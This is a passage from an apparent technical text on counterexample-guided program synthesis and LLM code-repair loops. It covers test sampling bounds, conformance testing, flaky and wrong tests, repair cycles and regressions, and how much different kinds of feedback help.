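The failure rate also depends on where the inputs come from. If a tester runs the sorting function that drops duplicates on lists of five numbers, each drawn at random from a million possibilities, only about one list in 100,000 contains a duplicate, so 300 tests miss the fault 99.7 percent of the time. It is then true that the function fails on fewer than 1 percent of such lists, but this is useless to someone sorting exam grades, where duplicates are common. If the tester draws the numbers from 0 to 9 instead, 70 percent of the lists contain a duplicate, and the first or second test will probably expose the fault.

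A tester who wants to know how the program will perform in use should sample real inputs, or inputs close to them. Oversampling awkward cases, such as duplicates, empty lists and extreme values, is better for finding faults. Because the two distributions differ, a failure rate measured on one doesn't carry over to the other.

### Testing one candidate after another

A loop checks many candidates, and each check is another chance for a bad one to get through. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) showed how to limit the total risk. Angluin started with the equivalence query, which is a correctness query with a single target. A human expert can't be expected to answer such queries reliably, but can give the right output for a given input. Angluin therefore replaced each query with a batch of random inputs. If the candidate gets one wrong, that input is the counterexample; otherwise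 the loop accepts the candidate.

The risk δ has to cover the whole run, and nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. Angluin allows the first candidate half of the total risk, the next one a quarter, then an eighth and so on. The parts never add up to more than δ. For candidate number i, the risk is δ/2ⁱ, and the formula for a single candidate then gives a sample size of

qᵢ = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i · ln 2)

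With ε at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the first candidate must pass 369 tests and the tenth must pass 993. Each round raises the requirement by about 69 tests. Most faulty candidates are rejected after far fewer tests, because the round ends at the first failure.

Angluin's rule of halving the risk each time is simple, but it requires many tests for later candidates. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, where candidate i receives 1/(i(i + 1)), also add up to 1 but shrink much more slowly. With these fractions, the tenth candidate needs 770 tests and the hundredth needs about 1,200, compared with about 7,200 for the hundredth under Angluin's rule.

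One of Angluin's examples shows why sampling can take far less work than exact identification. Each program in the class again returns true on a different single input, this time a string of n bits, like a password. Exact identification can take 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries, while the number of random samples grows only in proportion to n. But if all 64-bit strings are equally likely, the samples will almost never include the password. The method then returns a program that accepts some other string. This program counts as a success because it is wrong on only two of the 2⁶⁴ inputs, the real password and the string it accepts instead.

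### Solvers that call black-box components

Sampling treats the whole program as a black box even if most of it would fit into a formula. Polgreen, Reynolds and Seshia (2021), in *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles*, keep the formula and let the solver run only the components that it can't analyse. The check of a candidate goes as follows:

1. The solver treats the component as an unknown function that could return anything, and looks for an input on which the candidate violates the specification.
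2. If it finds one, it runs the component on the values involved. If the real answers confirm the violation, the input is a counterexample.
3. If they don't, the solver stores the answers as facts and searches again.
4. If no violation is possible, whatever the component might return on inputs not yet tried, the candidate is correct.

How much work this takes depends on the specification. Suppose a candidate computes `max(price(x), 0)`, where `price` is a black box, and the result must never be negative. That holds for any price, so the solver can prove it without running `price`. But if the candidate has to match a black-box reference program on every input, knowing the program's outputs for fifteen of sixteen possible inputs doesn't determine the last output. The solver then has to try every input, which for two 32-bit integers is as infeasible as it was with tests.

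Polgreen and colleagues prove that any program their algorithm returns is correct. They prove that a check always ends only if the component has a finite number of possible inputs and the rest of the formula belongs to a decidable theory. In a decidable theory, a procedure can always determine whether a formula has a solution. The component must also always give the same answer to the same input. The algorithm runs it once for each input and keeps the answer, so a single wrong answer can lead to a false proof.

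Their prototype, Delphi, did best on problems that are awkward to express as formulas. Asked for three prime numbers whose product is 76, the established solver CVC4 failed with a recursive definition of "prime", while Delphi succeeded in under a second by calling a small program that tests for primes. On 112 problems about keeping a control system stable, Delphi solved 104 and CVC4 solved 16, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. Calling a black-box program offered no advantage on 150 problems already given as plain examples, where Delphi solved 148 and CVC4 solved all of them.

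Sometimes it isn't practical to use a solver in the checker. Saha (2019), in *Learning Frameworks for Program Synthesis*, used a test generator to learn the conditions that hold before and after a method runs. A verification engine was too slow and would have required someone to first supply loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats.

### Where a few tests come close to proof

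For some kinds of program, passing a limited number of tests establishes that the program is correct for every input. This works when the program's structure ensures that any fault would make at least one of those tests fail.

One such case is the *Mealy machine*, which has a finite number of states and produces an output for each input. For example, a lamp with one button should turn on, off, on, off and so on with each press. If the real lamp has at most two states, three presses are enough to confirm this pattern. The outputs "on, off" show that the lamp has changed state, and the next "on" shows that it has returned to its starting state, so the pattern has to repeat.

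The W-method, which Chow published in 1978, constructs such suites for any machine of this type. In the notation of *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024), the suite is

T = P · I^(≤ k+1) · W

Each test begins with a sequence from P, a set of input sequences that together reach every state in the specification. It continues with any sequence of up to k + 1 inputs and ends with a sequence from W, a set of input sequences whose outputs distinguish the states. A machine that passes all these tests is equivalent to the specification if it has at most k more states than the specification.

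What a passing suite establishes depends on that limit. A lamp with a third state could turn on, off and on again, then stay on. It passes the suite for k = 0 but fails the one for k = 1, which includes a fourth press. A lamp that sticks after a thousand presses needs about a thousand states, and no suite for a small k will detect it. Larger values of k quickly become impractical. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts the number of tests on the order of |S|² · |I|^(k+1), where |S| is the number of states in the specification and |I| is the number of possible inputs. With ten states and ten inputs, that is about a thousand tests for no extra states and a hundred million for five.

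Later work has changed the assumption but not removed it. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) permits many extra states as long as a known sequence followed by a few more inputs reaches each of them. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method to a broader family of machines, but the tester must still fix the set of possible faulty machines beforehand. Ordinary software rarely comes with a useful limit of this kind, since a single 32-bit counter gives a program more than four billion states.

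Polynomials are another case. Two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most d, agree on at most d inputs, so agreement on d + 1 different inputs proves that they are identical. For several variables, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma bounds the chance that a random test misses a difference. If a tester draws each variable at random from m numbers, two different polynomials of total degree at most d agree with probability at most d/m. For example, a random test using whole numbers from 0 to 999,999 fails to distinguish addition from multiplication with probability at most two in a million. (They agree only on 0, 0 and 2, 2.) Because a wrong polynomial is wrong on almost every input, one random test of a polynomial can be stronger evidence than 300 tests of an arbitrary program.

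The tester has to know that the candidate is a polynomial and have an upper limit on its degree. A single branch such as `if x == 123456: return 0` breaks the guarantee, and most software has many branches. Machine arithmetic can also break it. With 32-bit integers, the polynomials 2³¹ · x and 0 agree on half of all inputs (the even numbers), although neither has degree above 1. The lemma holds for arithmetic modulo a prime number, so a tester can often avoid this problem by comparing the polynomials modulo a prime.

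### Inputs that separate the candidates

If several programs pass all the tests, the most useful next test is one on which they disagree. Jha, Gulwani, Seshia and Tiwari built a synthesis method on this idea in 2010, for cases where there is no complete specification or checking a program against it is impractical. Jha and Seshia call the central step a *distinguishing-input query*. The generator submits its candidate and the examples so far to a solver, which looks for another program that fits the examples but differs from the candidate on some input. If the solver finds one, a reference program or a person supplies the correct output for that input, which eliminates at least one of the two programs.

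This would have prevented the false acceptance in the threshold example. After the tests for 2, 7 and 13, the thresholds from 7 to 12 remain:

| Programs to separate | Distinguishing input | Correct output | Thresholds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 12 and x > 7 | 10 | true | 7 to 9 |
| x > 9 and x > 7 | 8 | false | 8 and 9 |
| x > 9 and x > 8 | 9 | false | 9 only |

Three more answers leave a single program, and nobody had to choose the inputs 8, 9 and 10 in advance. That program is correct if the class contains a correct program and all the answers were right. If the real rule isn't a threshold, the method still ends with one threshold, which is wrong. The 2010 method therefore finishes with a correctness query, but it needs this demanding check only once, not in every round.

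Because no solver can search the programs that a language model might write, a loop can instead generate several candidates, run them on the same inputs and see where their outputs differ. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) groups candidates whose outputs match on every generated input. It returns a program from the largest group if that group is big enough, and otherwise returns nothing. *Semantic Voting* (2026) has the model first list types of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, and then produce several examples of each, which makes differences between candidates more likely to show.

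Agreement between candidates is limited evidence that they are correct, because they all come from the same model and may share a misunderstanding. Disagreement is more informative, since at least one candidate must be wrong if the specification allows only one output. An input on which candidates disagree is therefore a good one to ask a reviewer about. Reviewers may find another form of question easier to answer. Users of the system in *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) were more accurate when choosing between descriptions of what the program should do than when answering questions about individual inputs.

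### Wrong and flaky tests

All these methods assume that a program that fails a test is incorrect. In the threshold example, one wrong expected output removed the only correct program. Even when there are many correct programs, a wrong expected output removes them all if the specification allows only one output for that input, because they all produce that output. A better generator or more rounds won't fix this.

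Incorrect tests are common enough to plan for, especially when a language model writes them. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) ran four models with four test-generation methods on 895 functions. In 623 of the 14,320 results, or 4.4 percent, the tests' expectations contradicted the reference implementation. Code coverage doesn't reveal this, because a test can run every line and still expect the wrong result. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) found that only about half of the tests from plain prompting passed, though many of the others were invalid code. Tests that people maintain can be wrong too. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that about 30 percent of the public tasks in one coding benchmark are broken, some because their tests reject correct solutions.

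A loop carries a further risk if the model sees the candidate while writing tests, because it may write tests that require the candidate's bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, gave eleven models faulty Java methods from real projects and asked for tests. One method should have treated two pieces of text as equal if their characters matched, but returned false when Java stored them as different types. A model took this for the intended behaviour and wrote a test that required it. Such a test passes the faulty program (a false acceptance) and fails the corrected one (a false alarm). Faulty code led to significantly more of these tests than the corrected code did, and to fewer tests that exposed the fault. Results improved when the model first described what the method was meant to do, then wrote the tests from the description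 alone. Adding the description while leaving the code in the prompt was not enough. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) suggests that relying on programmers to spot the bad tests is risky.

Flaky tests are harder to detect because they usually give the correct result. Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software*, ran the tests of the quantum programming library Qiskit 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. Only 62 of 27,026 tests were flaky, and half of those failed in fewer than about 9 runs out of 10,000. By the formula for random testing, it takes more than 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a test with that failure rate fail. Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier study of ordinary software in which ten reruns revealed only 26 percent of the flaky tests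 and a thousand reruns revealed 67 percent. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) concludes that reading the test code is often no substitute for these runs.

Flakiness is a bigger problem in OpenStack, a collection of cloud software. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that flaky tests shared between projects affected 55 percent of its 649 projects. Models can also add flaky tests. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (Berndt, Bach and colleagues, 2026) found that when two 2024 models extended the test suites of four database systems, the new tests were flaky slightly more often than the existing ones. The models also copied flakiness from examples. When the researchers planted a flaky check in the example tests, it reappeared in two-thirds of the new tests for one system and half of those for another. Of the 115 flaky tests they examined,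 72 required results in an order the database doesn't guarantee, so they reject a correct program whenever the rows arrive in a different order.

Even rare flakiness adds up over a long run. If a suite has 20 tests and each fails by accident 9 times in 10,000, a correct program fails the suite only 1.8 percent of the time, but the chance of at least one accidental failure over 50 rounds is 59 percent. The loop can avoid most of this by rerunning a failed test before storing it as a counterexample. If accidental failures are independent, the chance of two in a row is less than one in a million. But a server that is short of memory can make the same test time out twice, so it is safer to repeat the test later or on another machine. Rerunning won't reveal a test that is consistently wrong, but running the whole suite on a program known to be correct before the loop starts can.

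## Keeping earlier counterexamples excluded when the generator is a language model

Unlike a solver, a language model can return a program that fails on a stored counterexample. For the sketch `return x > ??`, the stored inputs 5 and 12 become the constraints "5 > c is false" and "12 > c is true", so a solver can return only a threshold c that satisfies both. In a language model's prompt, the same two inputs make some programs more likely than others but don't rule any out, so the elimination proof's limit on the number of rounds no longer applies.

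Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) deliberately accept this loss in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*. Their system protects the security of code that a language model keeps revising. It gives the model written failure reports instead of formal constraints, so it can handle security properties that are hard to formalize.

### How a loop ends up in a cycle

Suppose a function should return true for leap years. A leap year is divisible by 4, but a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The checker tests 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024 in that order, and each prompt contains only the latest candidate and the first test it failed. In the code, `y % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by 4.

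| Round | Candidate | Failing test | Candidate returns | Test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `y % 4 == 0` | 1900 | true | false |
| 2 | `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0` | 2000 | false | true |
| 3 | `y % 4 == 0` | 1900 | true | false |

Each change fixes the newest failure and brings back the previous one. The prompt for round 4 is the same as for round 2, so the loop can alternate between these two wrong programs forever. A solver with both 1900 and 2000 as constraints could return neither program. Current models know the leap-year rule, but a company's own rules for discounts or holidays could easily produce the same pattern.

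Some repair loops leave earlier failures out of the prompt by design. *SEDCoT* (2026) describes a system that translates COBOL programs into another language. In each repair round, the prompt includes results only for the tests that the current translation fails. Once a translation passes a test, the next prompt omits that test and contains no warning against breaking it again.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, observed cycles when they repeatedly asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, to find and fix bugs in 800 C++ programs. The models saw only the current version of each program, without tests or history. With random sampling switched off, each version determines the next, so a run that repeats a version will cycle forever. Some runs alternated endlessly between a correct program and an incorrect one.

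Cycles were much more common when the models edited one passage at a time than when they rewrote the whole file. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite keeps the program's logic consistent, while a local edit often needs a second edit to compensate. The models had no tests, so the experiment doesn't show how often a loop with tests would cycle.

### How often repair undoes earlier successes

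In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) measured regressions in a loop that does run checks. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large wrote Terraform code, which describes the servers, storage and access rules of a cloud system, for 458 tasks. A syntax check and Checkov, which looks for insecure settings, listed the errors, and the model had up to five rounds to fix them. The feedback didn't tell the model which checks its code already passed. The study covers 5,968 timelines, each following one task under one combination of settings from the first version of the code to the last.

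A regression here is a Checkov check that passes in one round and fails in the next. One check can apply to several resources, such as two storage areas, which makes regressions hard to count. If both areas are encrypted and a repair leaves only one encrypted, the encryption check now passes for one and fails for the other. Agyekum and Santos therefore counted in two ways:

| | Inclusive count | Strict count |
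|---|---|---|
| What counts as a regression | The check passes for at least one resource, then fails for at least one | The check passes for every resource it applies to, then fails for every one |
| Timelines with a regression | 823 (13.8%) | 194 (3.3%) |
| Repair steps with a regression | 24.8% | 5.2% |
| Regressions that a later round corrected | 36.6% | 44.0% |

For the steps examined, the true rate lies between the strict and inclusive counts. The strict count is too low because it misses the storage example, and the inclusive count is too high because it treats a check as a regression when it passes for one resource and fails for another in both rounds, even if nothing has changed.

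The rates per timeline also make a single repair step look safer than it is. Only 4,440 steps in the study had Checkov results both before and after the repair, so at least 1,528 timelines had no step in which a regression could have shown up. Those timelines still count towards the total.

Of the 2,639 individual regressions in the inclusive count, 967 (36.6 percent) disappeared in a later round, usually the next one. The rest remained until the end of the timeline, so preventing regressions is better than relying on the loop to fix them.

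Agyekum and Santos attribute 79 percent of the steps with an inclusive regression to restructuring, in which the model adds, removes or renames whole resources. An automatic classifier assigned these causes, and nobody checked them by hand. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. This seems to favour small edits, although Wang-Lin and colleagues found more cycles with small edits. Larger rewrites may also be more common on harder problems.

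The inclusive count varied widely between models. When the prompt included extracts from security documentation, Mistral Large regressed in 33 to 41 percent of timelines and Gemini in 2 to 5 percent, depending on the sampling temperature. Neither model had any strict regressions in these runs. Data collection began in December 2024 and each configuration ran only once, so the percentages are a rough guide at best to what a current model would do.

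Agyekum and Santos also report that 1,698 timelines (28.5 percent) contain an oscillating check, which either passes, fails and passes again, or fails, passes and fails again. This doesn't fit their other results. Both patterns include a change from pass to fail, so at least 1,698 timelines should have an inclusive regression, but they report only 823. Similarly, one check on access permissions oscillates in 925 timelines but has only 298 regressions in total.

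Missing rounds may explain part of the difference. The published totals for each round add up to 12,826 sets of Checkov results, which implies at least 6,858 pairs of successive results within timelines. The regression count uses only 4,440 pairs because it skips any pair separated by a missing round. If the oscillation count includes the skipped pairs, it can include changes that the regression count omits. The oscillation count may also include checks that pass and fail for different resources in the same round. Agyekum and Santos don't explain the difference, so the 28.5 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often repair loops cycle.

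### Reminders and reruns

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* that repeating all the earlier requirements in every prompt reduces regressions only a little. They gave six models 542 small Python tasks and then asked for seven changes to each program, such as validating inputs, storing earlier results or moving the function into a class. None of these changes was supposed to affect the behaviour that the original tests covered, so the researchers reran those tests after every change. Depending on the model, 40 to 73 percent of the programs passed fewer tests at the end than at the start.

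Ma and colleagues classified 384 failures by hand. In 56 percent, the new code conflicted with an earlier requirement, most often because new validation rejected inputs that the program should have accepted. They attributed only 21 percent to requirements that the model had wholly or partly lost. Reminding the model of earlier requirements does little to prevent the conflicts, because it may fail to combine two requirements even when it has lost neither.

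Ma and colleagues then compared reminders with reruns on two models, the large DeepSeek-V3 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For the reruns, the loop ran the original tests after each change. If the new version passed fewer tests than the previous one, the model could try once more from the last version that had passed. The table gives the share of programs that passed fewer tests at the end than at the start.

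| Model | No remedy | Earlier requirements repeated in the prompt | Tests rerun, with one retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.2% | 36.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.9% | 68.3% | 54.8% |

Using both remedies together was slightly worse than using reruns alone. Some regressions remained because the loop kept the faulty version if the retry passed even fewer tests. The same tests controlled the retries and measured the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show whether untested behaviour also improved.

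### The store-and-rerun procedure

A loop with a fixed specification can enforce its stored counterexamples more strictly:

1. When the checker refutes a candidate, save the candidate and store the counterexample as a test, with its input and expected output.
2. Compare each new candidate with all the earlier ones, ignoring spacing and comments. If it is a repeat, reject it and tell the model so.
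3. Run every stored test on the candidate. If any test fails, reject the candidate.
4. After a rejection in step 2 or 3, give the model all the stored tests and the last candidate that reached the costly check. That candidate fails only the newest stored test, so it is usually a good one to continue from.
5. If the candidate passes all the stored tests, run the costly check, such as a human review or a long search for differences from a reference program.
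6. If this check finds a new counterexample, return to step 1. Otherwise, accept the candidate.
7. If the loop uses up its budget of attempts, stop and report failure.

In the leap-year run, the loop rejects the third candidate in step 2. It then returns the second candidate to the model with the tests for both 1900 and 2000, so the prompt no longer leads the model to fix one failure by reintroducing the other.

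Step 3 would catch a repeated candidate anyway, but step 2 shows that the model has started to cycle. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alerts the model when this happens. A repeated error type is a much weaker sign of cycling. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) describes a model that produced a type error, a wrong result and another type error on one problem, then solved it on the next attempt.

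Rerunning stored tests matters most when the inputs checked can vary between rounds, as with a reviewer or random testing. Suppose a leap-year checker draws 300 random years from 1 to 2400 in each round. The candidate `y % 4 == 0` is wrong for 18 of the 2,400 years and passes about 10 percent of the time. The candidate `y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0` is wrong for only 6 and passes about 47 percent of the time. If the model proposes each of them again after the checker has refuted both, the loop has about a 53 percent chance of accepting one. Rerunning stored tests for 1900 and 2000 reduces that chance to zero.

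If the checker is a fixed suite that runs in full on every candidate, it already rejects any candidate that fails on an earlier counterexample, so a separate store of counterexamples is redundant. Saving the candidates still helps detect cycles.

Chen and colleagues use a similarly strict gate. Their system retries a rejected change a fixed number of times and then keeps the old program. The number of vulnerabilities that their analysis tool reports can therefore never rise, so their perfect score on this measure follows from the design and doesn't show that the programs stayed secure. When the tool was the only safeguard, security weakened without triggering any of the tool's rules in 20.8 percent of runs, compared with 12.5 percent without any safeguard. Typically, the model deleted a function that validated inputs, and the tool detected no fault in the remaining code.

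### What the procedure restores

A loop that follows these steps never accepts a program that fails a stored counterexample. It also restores the limit on how many candidates the slow check can refute. Twenty reliable tests can again refute at most twenty candidates, however many the model proposes in between. This saves significant time when each check takes a reviewer an hour.

The procedure puts no limit on the number of proposals. Unlike a solver, a language model can keep proposing programs that the loop has already rejected. It may never propose a program that passes, even if a very short one exists.

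The procedure enforces a stored test even when its expected output is wrong. If many otherwise different candidates fail the same test, someone should check that test before concluding that the model is at fault.

### The 4/δ theorem

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a formula for how long a loop between a language model and a verifier will take. They model the loop as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state. The four stages, in order, are writing the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants and proving the program correct with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the loop repeats a stage until it succeeds before moving to the next.

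Let E be the expected number of attempts at one stage. The loop always makes a first attempt, and with probability 1 − δ it is then back where it started:

E = 1 + (1 − δ) · E, so E = 1/δ

Four stages therefore take 4/δ attempts on average, or 10 if δ is 0.4. The probability of failing k times in a row at one stage is (1 − δ)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows, so the loop finishes with probability 1.

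This part of the theorem is correct under its assumptions, and 4/δ is then the exact average, not just an upper limit. Dantas and colleagues also give the average as 4/δ − 3, but that can't be right, because it would mean that the loop completes four stages in one attempt when every attempt succeeds.

Their formula for unusually long runs is also wrong, which matters to anyone who uses it to set a time limit. They bound the probability of needing more than k attempts by a constant multiplied by (1 − δ)ᵏ. For δ = 0.4, the constant is 10 (taking the largest row sum as the matrix norm), so 14 attempts should be enough for 99 percent of runs. But a run is still unfinished after k attempts whenever fewer than four of them have succeeded. The exact probability is

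P(more than k attempts) = Σᵢ₌₀³ C(k, i) · δⁱ · (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ⁱ

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k attempts. For k = 14 this gives 12 percent, not 1 percent. It takes 22 attempts to cover 99 percent of runs, more than twice the average.

Dantas and colleagues present 90,000 trials as empirical confirmation of the theorem, but the trials used no language model or verifier. For each of nine values of δ, a script drew 10,000 sets of four random numbers from the distribution that the theorem assumes and summed each set. All 90,000 trials took about a tenth of a second. At δ = 0.4 the average sum was 10.058, which confirms the arithmetic but gives no evidence about real loops. They leave tests with language models to future work.

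The assumptions matter a great deal. In every row of the table below, 40 percent of first attempts at a stage succeed on average, so measuring first attempts would give δ = 0.4 each time.

| How success depends on the task or on earlier attempts | Result over four stages |
|---|---|
| Every attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, as in the theorem | 10 attempts on average |
| δ is 0.7 for half of the tasks and 0.1 for the other half | About 23 attempts on average |
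| δ is 1 for 40 percent of the tasks and 0 for the rest | 60 percent of the tasks never finish |
| The chance starts at 0.4 in each stage and halves after every failure there | About 86 percent of runs never finish |
| Every failure sends the program back to the first stage | About 63 attempts on average |

When tasks differ in difficulty, the hard ones take up most of the attempts, so putting the average success rate into the formula underestimates the number of attempts needed. Dantas and colleagues collect typical values of δ from other studies, ranging from 0.36 to 0.88, but several of these are success rates across a set of tasks. One comes from a system that proved 47.9 percent of a set of theorems with one attempt at each. That result doesn't show whether a second attempt at a theorem it failed to prove would succeed 47.9 percent of the time or never.

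Some tasks appear to be out of reach for a given model. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* reports that every model tested failed to solve the same several problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, even after four rounds of repair. These were older models, and stronger ones may solve those problems easily, but any model is likely to have a limit.

The theorem also doesn't account for history. A model stuck in the leap-year cycle has no chance of success while the cycle lasts, however well it did on its first attempt. Even a chance that is always above zero doesn't guarantee eventual success, as the row with the halving chance shows. Moving back to an earlier stage is just as realistic, because code the model rewrites to satisfy the solver may no longer compile.

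The loop is certain to finish if the chance of success never falls below some fixed positive level and the program never moves back a stage. If that level is δ, the average number of attempts is at most 4/δ. But you can't tell from a run of failures whether such a level exists. If the chance of success is 1 in 1,000, twenty attempts will all fail 98 percent of the time, and the record will look exactly like that of a task the model can never solve.

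## What to tell the generator after a failure

A failed check usually yields more information than the fact that the candidate failed, and the loop's designer has to decide how much of it to put in the next prompt. A solver needs only the failing input and the correct output because it works out the consequences itself, but a language model may do better if the prompt states them.

### What each kind of feedback rules out

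Suppose a function sorts parcels into small, medium and large by weight, in whole kilograms from 0 to 15. Parcels up to a lower limit are small, heavier ones up to an upper limit are medium, and the rest are large. There are 120 possible pairs of limits. The correct pair is 4 and 9, and the candidate uses 4 and 12. Each row of the table adds one kind of feedback to the feedback in the rows above it.

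| Feedback | Example | Programs it rules out | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | "Wrong" | The candidate itself | 119 |
| Error message | "Weight test failed" | No others here | 119 |
| Failing input | "Wrong for 10 kg" | All that also return "medium" for 10 kg | 60 |
| Expected output | "10 kg is large" | All that return anything else for 10 kg | 45 |
| Direction of repair | "The upper limit is too high" | No others here | 45 |
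| Location of the faulty reasoning | "Your argument for the upper limit is invalid, but the one for the lower limit holds" | All with a lower limit other than 4 | 5 |

This error message adds nothing, but one that names a line or a type can rule out every program that repeats the same mistake there. A failing input alone rules out only programs that make the same error on it, so 15 of the remaining 60 pairs classify a 10 kg parcel as small.

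The direction of repair is redundant in this example, because a 10 kg parcel can be large only if the upper limit is below 10. Without the failing input, the direction would have left 66 pairs. For the last row, the model must explain its choices and a checker must examine the explanation.

The checker limits what the loop can tell the generator. A property-based test, for example, often supplies only the failing input. Reporting more detail can also make a test weaker evidence about the program afterwards, because the test has helped shape the program.

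### How much models gain from the detail

These counts assume that the generator draws every available conclusion. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models actually gain from different kinds of feedback. Five models each had one attempt per kind of feedback to repair each of 572 faulty Python programs.

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
|---|---|
| Tests, static analysis, a bare notice and informed advice together | 63.6% |
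| Advice from a model that had seen the correct program | 62.9% |
| Failing tests with expected outputs | 57.9% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Messages from a static analyser | 49.2% |
| Advice from a model that had not seen the correct program | 48.8% |

A bare notice of failure was enough for more than half of the programs, and showing the failing tests added only about five percentage points. Advice from a model without the solution did worse than no advice, which is a reason to be cautious about loops in which one model comments on another's code. Advice from a model that had the solution did well, but that may be partly because it gave away some of the solution.

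Static analysis examines code without running it, and its messages can point to the wrong problem. In one example, the program called a function with too many arguments. The analyser reported unused arguments, and the model's repair left the real error in place.

The value of test feedback also depends on what a failing test prints. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of the Python experiment and again found that test feedback did better than the bare notice, by 60.4 to 57.5 percent for GPT-4o. They then tried 50 Java programs with logic errors on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. It repaired 43 with the bare notice and 41 with test output, not a significant difference. The Java tests used `assertTrue`, which reports that a condition was false but not which values made it false, so the test feedback contained little more than pass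 or fail. A check that prints the expected and actual values, such as `assertEquals`, gives the model more information.

A second attempt can succeed by chance, so feedback may not be the reason a repair works. Measuring the effect of feedback requires a control in which the model retries without it. *RTLuminate* (2026) includes this control for hardware code. Raw simulator output raised the pass rate by five to six percentage points over retrying without feedback, and the gain was larger when a small language model first interpreted the failures.

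*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) compared real feedback with a placebo that kept the overall progress figures but removed the link between particular inputs and the faults they exposed. Real feedback seemed to hurt one model and help another, and the placebo did the same. In *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), by contrast, the content of the feedback mattered. All 15 runs reached a verified program when the model received the verifiers' results, while runs with only the compile-stage checks kept failing verification.

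More detailed feedback is not always better. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on puzzles and found that GPT-5-Thinking improved with more informative feedback under two styles of prompt but got steadily worse under a third.

### AutoCedar: adding the direction of repair

Vatsa and colleagues test feedback more cleanly, because their checker can prove a program correct. Their system, AutoCedar, writes policies in Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what in an application. Cedar's tools translate each policy into a formula, and an SMT solver checks that formula against a fixed target. The experiment keeps the checker the same and changes only the information given to the model.

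The target consists of sets of requests, and each type of check implies a direction of repair:

| Check | What the policy must do | Direction if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Allow every request in the set | Loosen: the policy denies a request it must allow |
| Ceiling | Allow no request outside the set, for a given type of user, action and resource | Tighten: the policy allows a request it must deny |
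| Workflow slice | Allow at least one request in the set | Expand: the policy denies all of them |

A failed workflow slice has no single counterexample, because allowing any one of its requests would satisfy it. A loop that can report only a failing input and its expected output therefore can't properly describe this type of failure.

In Vatsa and colleagues' example of a music-sharing app, band members and the producer may download an album's tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. When the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a correct policy, the solver returned a counterexample: a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar then sent the model a *repair packet* containing the counterexample, the text of the ceiling, the relevant rules from the candidate, and an instruction to tighten the conditions because the policy was too permissive. Ordinary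 code assembles these packets, so no second model can introduce a mistake.

To measure the effect, Vatsa and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, at its low reasoning setting, on 100 tasks. Each task included a prose description and a schema, which lists the user types, actions and attributes that a policy can mention.

| Information given to the model | Tasks solved | Mean violations left | Mean rounds | Total cost |
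|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 | 1.00 | $1.42 |
| The same with the target, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 | 1.00 | $1.62 |
| Raw verifier output after each failure | 94 | 0.10 | 2.37 | $5.73 |
| Repair packets after each failure | 100 | 0.00 | 2.20 | $5.83 |

Showing the model the target in advance didn't help it solve more tasks, but its failed policies were much closer to correct. With raw verifier output it solved about ten more tasks, and with repair packets it also solved the last six, at almost the same cost. If the two kinds of feedback were equally good, there would be about a 3 percent chance of the same one doing better on all six tasks where their results differed. That is reasonable evidence for the packets, though it comes from a single run of each condition.

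The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the direction itself. The packets also added the text of the violated rule, selected and ordered the evidence, and warned the model when it repeated an earlier candidate. A solver could have derived the direction from the failed check, so the packets plausibly helped by saving the model a step of interpretation that it sometimes got wrong.

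AutoCedar found a passing policy for all 221 tasks in the full benchmark with both models, averaging 1.67 rounds with GPT-5.5 and 2.51 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, against a limit of 20. Many of the tasks therefore needed little or no repair, so the results are weak evidence of how the packets would perform on much harder policies.

### How a proved policy can be wrong

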